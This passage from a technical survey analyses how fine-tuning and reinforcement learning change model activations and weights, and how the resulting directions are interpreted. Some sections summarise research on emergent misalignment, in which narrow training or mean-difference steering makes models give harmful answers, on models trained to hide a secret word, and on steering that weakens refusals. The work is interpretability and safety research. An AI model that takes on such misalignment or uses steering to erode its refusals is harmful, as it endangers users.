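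Earlier work had already transferred steering vectors this way. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a map without a rank limit, which sends a source vector v to Av + p. Bonás and colleagues drop the offset p when they transfer a direction, which is the consistent choice because it cancels from any difference:

(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂).

If p is large compared with Av, keeping it could make the mapped vectors for quite different behaviours look alike.

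Transfer also varies with the behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a response and mapped them from gemma-2-2b to gemma-2-9b. Some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all. A useful direction can evidently transfer even when most of the activation does not. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. But in the same project, tools built to describe and rebuild the small model's whole activations recovered only 33% to 39% of the variance in larger models' activations, compared with 63% in the small model's own.

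### Few channels and few directions

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, measured concentration differently, by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version specialised in maths on the same text. For each channel, meaning one output coordinate of one module, they averaged the absolute difference between the two models over all answer tokens. About 99% of channels had an average difference below 4.5, while a small fraction had much larger ones.

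Concentration of the difference in a few channels is a separate claim from low rank. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 channels differ between two models, and each varies independently. Then 1% of the channels hold the entire difference, but the effective rank is 100. If instead every channel changes by +1 in half of the examples and by −1 in the other half, the differences have rank one, yet no channel stands out. Rank depends on whether channels change together, and averaging absolute values one channel at a time discards that information. Rotating the coordinates can also change the channel count, but it leaves every singular value unchanged.

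Even the top 1% of channels includes 17,505, spread over all layers and modules, so they could span thousands of directions. Some may rank highly only because they have large values in both models, as the coordinates with massive activations do.

Jin and colleagues describe the top 1% as specific to an ability, but the overlaps suggest that they depend more on language:

| Two sets of top channels | Overlap |
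|---|---|
| English maths and English science | 67.6% |
| Arabic maths and Arabic science | 80.9% |
| English maths and Arabic maths | 25.3% |
| English science and Arabic science | 26.5% |

The channels that differ most in activation overlap by only 3.8% to 5.6% with the channels whose weights differ most, compared with 1% expected by chance. Large activation differences are therefore a poor guide to where training changed the model most. This makes sense because a change in an early layer can alter activations in every later layer.

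To test whether the selected channels matter, Jin and colleagues moved the weights behind them, 4.73% of all parameters, part of the way from the maths model's values towards the general model's. Average science accuracy in nine languages rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, which closed 28% of the gap to the general model's 25.5%. Three standard ways of merging models scored 13.0% to 13.4%. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The general model is barely above chance and the maths model is far below it, so the gain may show only that the edited model gave an answer in a usable form more often.

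## Models before and after further training

When two checkpoints of a model process the same text, every difference between their activations comes from the training in between. Researchers can measure the rank of the change in both the weights and the activations, and the two ranks often differ.

### From weight changes to activation differences

A rank-one weight change ΔW = baᵀ changes the output for an input x by (aᵀx)b, which is always a multiple of b. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to train a model further that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and adds r of these rank-one terms to each chosen matrix.

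A "rank-one" adapter usually has rank one in each matrix it changes, so one that covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers has 448 rank-one terms. Two of the seven matrices write directly to the residual stream, and their terms alone can spread the activation differences over 128 directions by the last layer. The other five act inside the attention module and the MLP, where later steps can turn one direction into many.

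A full-rank change can do the opposite and shift every activation by almost the same vector. Let m be the average input and e the part that varies, so that

ΔWx = ΔWm + ΔWe.

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose ΔW rotates every vector and rescales it by the same factor, which makes it full-rank. If the squared length of m is nine times the average squared length of e, this constant term accounts for 90% of the average squared length of the differences. The uncentred spectrum of the differences would therefore look close to rank one, although ΔW is as far from rank one as possible.

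Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a shift in activations can replace a weight change. In most current models, the MLP computes

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h),

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For small changes, training W_g and W_u alters the output through ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. Shifting the input by Δh alters it through W_gΔh and W_uΔh, in the same two places. The match is only one of form, because a single Δh would have to reproduce both changes at once. Training W_d also adds a term that has no counterpart when only the input shifts. A shift applied after the MLP avoids both problems, provided it can vary with the input.

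Adila and colleagues trained small shifts to the activations at the end of each layer. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. The shifts were trained from scratch, not extracted from a fine-tuned model, so the result shows that small adjustments to activations can reach similar accuracy to fine-tuning. It doesn't show that fine-tuning itself works by changing activations along a few directions.

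### A constant trace of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of constant shift in models trained on a single topic. The study covered 33 models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice in one field, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to favour cats from number sequences alone.

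Minder and colleagues ran each further-trained model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it over the samples.

These average vectors can be read in two ways. One is to insert the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, then list the tokens it predicts. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens fitted the training topic, depending on the model and the type of training. The other is to add the vector while the model writes, and the resulting text was much like the training data. For example, when the cat-loving model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

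To make the interpretation less subjective, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. An answer usually had to identify the broad topic to get a 2, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and five exchanges with the models | 91% | 30% |
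| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty exchanges, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The average difference clearly contains information about the training, but it is less clear that the model uses that information. To test this, Minder and colleagues patched the activations of models trained on false facts. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component. As a harder control than random vectors, they used 64 baseline directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat text.

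The replacement made all three models worse at predicting their training documents, by clearly more than the baseline directions did. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models got better at prediction. The Gemma model got slightly worse, by about as much as it did with the baseline directions, probably because its activations had moved so far that any replacement was disruptive. A rise in prediction error shows that the direction contributes to what the model learned, but it does not give a recovery fraction.

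Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. Every training document has the same topic, so the model can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time, and nothing in the training data discourages this on other text. If so, adding unrelated text should weaken the trace, and it did. With 40,000 training documents, adding 4,000 samples of web text reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000 samples, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The Llama model lost its trace with the smallest amount of web text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Training on fewer documents also weakened learning of the false facts.

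Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The narrow topic was easy to identify even when Minder and colleagues compared the narrowly trained chat model with the base model from before chat training. Single-topic training therefore seems to produce an unusually strong shared shift, so a low-rank difference in such a model is poor evidence about ordinary post-training.

### Misalignment that spreads beyond the training topic

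Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour well outside that task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If a shift in activations shared across prompts causes this, the activation differences on training prompts should predict those on unrelated test prompts.

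Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied activation differences in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded activations on the prompts alone, before and after this training, and applied PCA to the differences for the training prompts. They then rebuilt the difference for each test prompt from the mean difference across training prompts plus the leading components. With 128 components, the rebuilt and actual differences had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token.

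A cosine of 0.7 means that the 128 components and the mean together account for at least 49% of a difference's squared length, and a cosine of 0.9 means at least 81%. By comparison, 129 random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would account for about 2.5%, so the test differences overlap heavily with the training differences. But the cosine rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues added components, with no sign that a few were enough. Some of the overlap could come from the chat format, if it makes every prompt end in the same token.

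The match was better for test prompts that resembled the training prompts. At the middle layer, the overlap between a test prompt's original activation and those of the training prompts explained about 84% of the variation in how well its difference could be rebuilt. Overlap with random directions explained about 3%. We would expect this from the formula ΔWx, since the same weight change shifts similar inputs in similar ways. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26% of the variation.

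These measurements don't separate misalignment from other effects of fine-tuning. Training the same models on good advice might produce equally predictable differences. Cao and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by intervening on the original Qwen3.5-27B, adding the average difference from insecure-code training. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request tested, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Low-rank subspaces of the differences preserved much of the effect.

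When Cao and colleagues added the vector at three times its natural length, the steered model's harmful answers contained less stray code than the fine-tuned model's. The tendency to write code may therefore depend on more than the average shift. Random vectors of the same length are an important comparison because Korznikov and colleagues had found that even random steering can weaken a model's refusals.

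### Rank-one updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the successful ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate given answers, and distillation takes those answers from a stronger model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the weight changes these methods produce. For each weight matrix, they kept only the leading singular direction of the total change, rescaled it to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. For reinforcement learning, this rank-one version averaged 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

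The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but the figure is a ratio of accuracies, which can be high even when none of the gains have been recovered. Another experiment by Cai and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. They found that the leading direction changed almost linearly during training, so they used checkpoints from the first 40% of training to predict the final rank-one update of Qwen3-8B. The accuracies below are averages over six benchmarks, and the first column lists the reinforcement learning algorithm.

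| Algorithm | 40% checkpoint | Predicted update | Fully trained | Ratio of accuracies | Share of remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99.9% | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 96% | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 95% | 47% |

For RLOO, the prediction reached 95% of the final accuracy, but the checkpoint had already reached 91%. (The predictions also had some help, since Cai and colleagues fitted them using accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks.)

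Rescaling also affects what the 99.17% means. If the leading direction holds 4% of the squared size of a weight change, rescaling it to the size of the full change makes it five times as large as training made it. Accuracy rose as Cai and colleagues enlarged the rank-one update, and peaked when the update was about 0.7 times the size of the full change. The result is closer to steering than to compression, because amplifying one direction is enough to produce most of the improvement even if the full change has a much higher rank.

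Several other singular directions also improved reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues added them one at a time. This suggests that many different changes can push the model into the same way of working, rather than each direction holding a separate part of the skill. The total changes from supervised fine-tuning and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger, and the model needed many more directions to show the gains.

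### Rank-one adapters

Another experiment seems to contradict the distillation result. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct twice on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, once by changing all the weights and once with a rank-one adapter.

| Benchmark | Original | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
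|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

These are true recovery fractions, though some are based on few questions. On the 30 AIME questions, the adapter added 8 correct answers and full fine-tuning added 11.

The two results are compatible. Cai and colleagues truncated a change after unrestricted training, which did not require the useful part to lie in one direction per matrix. Ward and colleagues restricted the change to one direction per matrix from the start of training. A task can therefore be solvable with rank-one changes even if ordinary training solves it with high-rank changes.

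The adapter is also more complex than "rank one" suggests, because it has the 448 terms from the example above, and each responds differently to each token. Removing the MLP terms did severe damage, while removing the attention terms did less. Ward and colleagues also tried steering along individual adapter directions, but the results were inconclusive. They saw an effect only beyond 50 times the normal size, and the model then mostly started to backtrack, with words such as "Wait". The experiment is good evidence that a small weight change is enough, but it doesn't identify a few activation directions that carry reasoning.

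### Steering a base model into reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) directly tested activation directions in nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" model trained to reason at length before answering. For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model's next token match the thinking model's.

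The combined system, or hybrid, works token by token:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system writes it.
2. If they disagree, the thinking model's activation selects a category.
3. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, with a strength set by a small network, and the base model writes the token.

The four thinking models trained purely by reinforcement learning give an average recovery of about 76% over three maths benchmarks, with steering at only 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues put the average at 11%, though their individual results average about 8%. The cleanest comparison uses three thinking models made from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on MATH-500:

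| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model's score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Recovery for QwQ-32B averaged about 20% across the three benchmarks. Evidently, some reinforcement learning during training was not enough to make a thinking model easy to imitate this way.

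Venhoff and colleagues ran strong controls on two model pairs, for which recovery with the full method averaged about 77%. With random vectors of the same length, recovery fell to −28% and −13%, meaning the hybrid did worse than the base model. With the right vectors but randomly chosen categories, recovery was 20% to 28%.

However, the vectors don't recover the gap by themselves, because the thinking model still runs and determines when to apply them. A choice among 15 vectors at a tenth of the tokens carries too little information to determine an answer. But knowing when to check a step may be a large part of reasoning well, and the hybrid relies on the thinking model for that. Venhoff and colleagues accept this, and conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities that the base model already has.

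Some of the gap may come from failures to finish or format answers rather than from weaker reasoning. In these tests, the 32B base model scored lower than the 7B one on MATH-500 (61% against 64%) and GSM8K (about 70% against 71.5%). A larger model in the same family is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so such failures probably lowered its scores. Steering could fix them easily.

Low recovery for distilled models may also mean either that distillation taught reasoning steps the base model lacked, or that the vectors were too simple to reproduce what the distilled models learned. The rank-one adapter gives some support to the second explanation, since it recovered most of the gain from similar training data. However, it started from a different version of the model and acted at every layer instead of one.

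### Weight changes that are not low-rank

Other weight changes have no dominant directions. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems. One run rewarded programs that passed the smaller tests, while another required them to also pass larger tests that slow programs fail. The researchers then subtracted one trained model's weights from the other's. In each matrix of differences, the ten largest singular values explained only 10% to 19% of the squared size, and the leading fifth of all directions still explained less than 80%.

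This is more concentrated than noise, since the top ten directions of a square noise matrix with 5,000 rows would hold at most 0.8%, but it is far from low-rank. It doesn't directly contradict Cai and colleagues, who subtracted the weights from before training. If the two programming runs share a change c and also have separate changes e₁ and e₂, the difference between them is e₁ − e₂, so a low-rank c would cancel however much it contributed to the model's skill.

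Although the weight difference was high-rank, behaviour changed smoothly when Zheng and colleagues moved the weights along it, both between the two models and beyond them in either direction. As they moved towards the strict model, fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers, while the share of solved problems stayed nearly constant over a wide range. The weight changes were spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63, but swapping only the middle half of the layers between the two models reproduced the whole shift in behaviour, so the size of a layer's weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

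The most severe failure of truncation comes from much smaller models. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained transformers with 0.3 to 2.2 million parameters from scratch on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97, until they could solve new examples. Xu then compressed the total weight change in two ways. One cut the change in each matrix to rank 64. The other treated all the weights as one long vector, applied an SVD to its path during training, and kept the five leading directions. The table shows average accuracy under the weakest and strongest weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guessing would score about 1%.

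| Parameters | Weight decay | Rank 64 in each matrix | Five path directions | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 0.1 | 67.3% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 million | 1.0 | 3.5% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 0.6 million | 0.1 | 86.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.6 million | 1.0 | 3.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| 2.2 million | 0.1 | 74.2% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| 2.2 million | 1.0 | 8.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

Rank 64 is half the maximum rank for most matrices in the two smaller models. Xu reports that truncating the changes to rank 50 kept about 88% of their squared size, but accuracy was at chance. As with activations, the model's performance can depend on the small part that truncation removes.

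The success of the path directions is weak evidence about the rank of what the models learned. A finished model differs from its starting point by a single vector in the space of all weights, so one direction is always enough to store it, however complicated the model is. The number of path directions measures how much training changed course. In a high-dimensional space, the leading direction of a long random walk, measured from its start, holds 8/π² of the squared length, or 81%, and the first three hold 93%. Xu's training paths had 90% to 97% in the first direction and over 96% in the first three, so they were straighter than a random walk.

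### Switching on an ability and teaching a new one

The results bear on different claims about low rank, and none of them concerns agreement between layers.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Traces of narrow training | A shared shift, which implies concentration only if the rest of the difference is small |
| Differences in misaligned models | Some concentration, over about 128 directions; steering with the mean supports recovery |
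| Leading direction of reinforcement learning updates | Recovery from one amplified direction per weight matrix |
| Rank-one adapters | A low-rank weight change is enough, though ordinary training may not produce one |
| Base-to-reasoning hybrids | Recovery from 5 to 15 activation directions, if another model supplies the timing |
| Strict against loose programming rewards | Evidence against a low-rank weight difference between two trained models |
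| Modular arithmetic | Evidence against a low-rank weight change, and against recovery from truncated matrices |

Bringing out an existing ability might take fewer directions than teaching a new one, because the same vector can be added for every input. Suppose a model already has the ability and uses it whenever a vector u is present at some layer. Training then needs a weight change ΔW with ΔWxᵢ = u for every input xᵢ. If the inputs are linearly independent, some vector a satisfies aᵀxᵢ = 1 for all of them, so the rank-one change ΔW = uaᵀ is enough. Suppose instead that the model has to learn N unrelated facts, and each input xᵢ needs its own output yᵢ. If the outputs are also linearly independent, any ΔW that maps each xᵢ to yᵢ must have rank at least N.

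Much of the evidence fits this account. The arithmetic models started from random weights and had to learn everything, and truncation ruined their performance. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model can already produce occasionally, and one direction per matrix was nearly enough. Among distilled models, the hybrids recovered almost nothing for the two smallest and 12.5% to 31.8% on individual benchmarks for the two largest, whose base models presumably knew more. The traces of narrow training also fit, since the shared shift revealed the topic of the false documents much more reliably than the individual facts.

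But the comparison is confounded, because the arithmetic models are thousands of times smaller than the reasoning models, and distillation changes the weights far more than reinforcement learning does. Either difference could affect the rank even if it made no difference whether the ability was old or new. A cleaner test would be to train adapters of increasing rank on one model, once to bring out a skill it already shows under a good prompt and once to teach it invented facts. If the account is right, the rank needed for the facts should grow with the number of facts, while the rank needed for the skill should stay low however many examples the training uses.

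## Whether the directions can be read as features

Even if a few directions hold most of an activation difference, and restoring them closes most of the performance gap, the individual directions may not be features. A feature is a property of the text or the computation that the model represents and uses. A decomposition sets its axes by variance, and the model's features may lie at other angles in the same subspace. If each direction did match a feature, a person could use the directions to describe what the stronger version does differently, for example that it checks its work more often.

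### Two features at 60 degrees

Suppose a model represents how formal and how optimistic a text is along two directions of length one, f₁ and f₂, which are 60 degrees apart. The two properties vary independently across texts, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then C = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ, and

C(f₁ + f₂) = 1.5(f₁ + f₂),

C(f₁ − f₂) = 0.5(f₁ − f₂).

PCA therefore returns the bisector of the two features, which explains 75% of the variance, and the direction perpendicular to it, which explains 25%. Neither direction is a feature. The texts that score highest on the bisector are both formal and optimistic, so a person reading them might name the axis "press releases", although the model has no feature for press releases.

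Unequal variances bring only one of the PCA axes close to a feature. If formality (f₁) had four times the variance of optimism (f₂), the first axis would be 7 degrees from f₁, but the second would still be 37 degrees from f₂. PCA's axes are always perpendicular, so they can't both match features that aren't perpendicular to each other.

Perpendicular features have a different problem, which arises when their variances are similar. If the variances are equal, any two perpendicular axes in the features' plane each hold 50% of the variance in it, so PCA cannot single out the features. Near-equal variances are almost as bad, because when neighbouring singular values are close, the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it. With 200 examples, a typical sampling error rotates the axes by about 28 degrees if the true variances are 1.1 and 1.0, but by only 1.4 degrees if they are 10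 and 1.

Patching experiments can't resolve this. They use the projection P = UUᵀ, and rotating the axes by any rotation matrix R leaves it unchanged:

(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

Patching a five-dimensional subspace has the same effect whichever five axes describe it, so a recovery fraction of 90% is evidence about the subspace but not about whether the labels given to its axes are correct.

Separate axes may also be the wrong way to describe these directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Earlier work had found 192 directions in this model, three for each of the 64 squares (empty, current player's and opponent's). Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds every direction from one vector for the square and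 one for its state. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe predicted the state of the squares with about 99% accuracy, using 42% fewer parameters than 192 separate directions.

With 64 numbers per square, the probe's directions almost exactly matched the separately trained ones. This is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks, because a probe of that size can copy any 192 directions. The smaller probe suggests some sharing, though it only reduces the 64 numbers to 52. If the model combines squares and states in this way, a list of 192 named directions would be accurate but would not show how they are related.

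### Mean differences that add up several features

A mean difference has no axes to rotate, but it can mix many features into one vector. If feature j changes by an average of cⱼ between the two conditions, then

d̄ = Σ cⱼfⱼ.

If m perpendicular features change by the same amount, the mean difference has a cosine similarity of 1/√m with each of them, or 0.5 for four features and 0.25 for sixteen.

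*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) gives an example of such mixing. Xie subtracted Gemma-2-9B-it's activations on ordinary prompts from those on the same prompts with a formatting instruction. The mean differences for "all capital letters" and "all lowercase letters" had a cosine above 0.5, although the instructions are opposites. Suppose each mean difference is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, where the two specific parts are equally long and all three parts are perpendicular. The shared part then makes up more than half of each vector's squared length, or more than three quarters if the specific parts instead point in opposite directions. It may represent something like "the prompt ends with a formatting rule".

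Adding the lowercase vector still made 95.6% of answers lowercase without any instruction, compared with 80.0% when the prompt asked for lowercase. A vector can evidently control a behaviour even if much of the vector represents something else.

Different vectors can also control the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of prompt for extracting steering vectors, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly, so successful steering doesn't identify one vector as the behaviour's true direction. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions, so it is worth checking how closely they align before labelling their mean as a feature.

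### Strongest examples and steered outputs

The simplest way to name a direction is to collect the texts with the largest projections onto it and look for what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled directions, uses a language model to write the labels. Xie found that such labels can be misleading. Steering with a direction labelled as terms about audio production made 91.1% of answers lowercase. Steering with another, labelled as rules and conditions in user agreements, made 81.6% of answers uppercase, more than the 70.1% from an explicit instruction, possibly because legal documents often put whole clauses in capitals. The texts with the largest projections can share a topic as well as the property that the direction controls, and the topic is easier to notice.

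Another way to interpret a direction is to steer with it and read what the model writes. This tests the direction's effect, but that effect may be simpler than the direction's name suggests. Xie steered two models on GSM8K using directions that represent step-by-step reasoning. The steered models tended to begin their answers with a particular word, so Xie also gave the unsteered model that word. The table counts an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the response.

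| Intervention | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Mean difference | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| Its opening word ("If" or "First") | 16.4% | 58.2% |
| Autoencoder feature | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| Its opening word ("Since" or "to") | 18.4% | 51.6% |

One word did about as well as the vector in every case. The scores therefore fit the description "makes the model start with *First*" as well as "makes the model reason". Both may be true, because a suitable first word can start a worked solution. But some of the similarity between the word and the vector comes from the method, since Xie made the autoencoder steering fade within the first eight or nine tokens.

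Steering can also work through a pathway the model does not normally use, as in the patching illusion, so an effect on the output is not enough to show that the direction is one of the model's own features.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),

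ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than h. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ and penalises using many nonzero entries. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and researchers call these directions the autoencoder's features. They are candidates for features in the sense used here, since the model may or may not use them.

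The columns need not be perpendicular, so an autoencoder can in principle recover both features in the 60-degree example, but only if the features are sparse. If each is present in 10% of texts, independently of the other, then 95% of the texts with at least one feature have only one, and their activations lie along f₁ or f₂. If instead both are always present in normally distributed amounts, the activations form a smooth ellipse. Many other pairs of directions would produce the same distribution, so no method could identify the right pair from the activations alone.

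Researchers can compare a mean difference with autoencoder features by measuring the cosine between them. Xie did this for instructions given to Gemma-2-9B-it:

| Instruction | Cosine | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in Italian | 0.52 | 27% |
| Use lowercase | 0.50 | 25% |
| Answer in Arabic | 0.48 | 23% |
| Answer in German | 0.46 | 22% |
| Answer in Russian | 0.36 | 13% |
| Answer in Hindi | 0.30 | 9% |
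| Use a set number of sentences | 0.10 | 1% |

Xie compared the mean difference with the matching autoencoder feature for eight languages and found cosines from 0.30 to 0.52. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 coordinates would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is well above chance. But even for Italian, which had the highest cosine, 73% of the mean difference's squared length lies outside the feature's direction. Steering with either vector usually changed the language about equally well.

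Part of the rest probably comes from features that all such instructions share. In Xie's main tests, one autoencoder feature was among the five most active for all ten languages when the prompt named a language, and for none of them when it didn't. The autoencoder may also have split a single feature of the model into several, so a low cosine doesn't show which of the two vectors is the better description.

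### What AxBench found

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is the broadest comparison of these directions. It uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, the researchers gave the methods 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept, then measured how well each method detected it in new texts and steered the model to write about it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the response contains the concept, follows the request and reads fluently.

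| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference beat PCA and autoencoder features at both detecting concepts and steering. It detected concepts slightly better than prompting did, but all three methods were far worse than prompting at steering. The PCA result is weak evidence about decomposing paired differences, because neither version that Wu and colleagues tested used pairs matched by content. They applied the first only to texts that contained the concept, after subtracting their average. This finds whatever varies most among those texts, which may be their topic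 or length. They applied the second to differences between randomly paired texts, and it scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering.

Much of the autoencoders' poor detection comes from their labels. Choosing the feature using the training texts instead of its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The word-count baseline reached 0.914 without using the model's activations, so a direction that detects a concept at 0.94 may only be tracking vocabulary. The mean difference may also include a contrast between two writing styles, because GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it.

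The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but steered less than half as well. The 60-degree example shows why this can happen. Moving along f₁ adds formality without changing optimism, but measuring formality without picking up optimism requires a direction perpendicular to f₂, which is 30 degrees from f₁. Because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the best one for adding it, a name that fits one may not fit the other.

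Xie's later results were more favourable to autoencoders, though neither autoencoder features nor the mean difference is consistently closer to what the model uses. Single features beat the mean difference in seven of eight comparisons on maths problems. In formatting tests, the mean difference got the model to write in JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6% of cases, against 43.9% for the best single feature. For uppercase text, the autoencoder feature did better, at 81.6% against 65.5%.

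### Describing a difference in words

A recent alternative is to have a language model describe the difference vector directly. In a natural language autoencoder, one network turns an activation into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such networks, trained only on single activations, can also describe differences.

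The first test used word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", it added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the resulting description contained "queen". At the best token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the target word, depending on the model, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The third word alone might suggest the answer, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq". In cases where it never did, the descriptions still contained the target 77% to 82% of the time.

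The next experiment used versions of four models, each version trained to keep one secret word, with 20 words per model. The original model's activations were subtracted from the trained model's, and descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the trained models. The word was easiest to recover at positions before the user's prompt, so it was often readable without the model writing anything. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", also appeared in descriptions of models trained on other words. A description containing "book" is therefore weak evidence that the secret word is "book", which a researcher would discover only by comparing several models.

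The method worked less well on models trained on harmful advice. An AI agent used the descriptions to work out what the training had been about, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models and 3.55 for the method of Minder and colleagues. The descriptions tended to start with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and to mention the financial or medical topic only in passing.

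These descriptions call for care for two further reasons. First, the method rescales every vector to the same length before describing it, so a tiny difference produces as full a description as a large one. Second, a short description can leave out part of a mixture. The descriptions usually named the secret word and mentioned hiding something at different positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, extra training on differences raised the share of descriptions with the right secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for words held out of training, but words about secrecy became less common.

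The secret words make a good test because the right answer is known. A fluent description of the difference between correct and incorrect solutions could be wrong without anyone noticing, because there is no known answer to check it against.

### One refusal direction or five

Research on refusal, where a model declines a request, shows that features can be hard to count even when the directions clearly affect behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is a set of perpendicular directions and all their mixtures with positive weights, and directions throughout it affect refusal.

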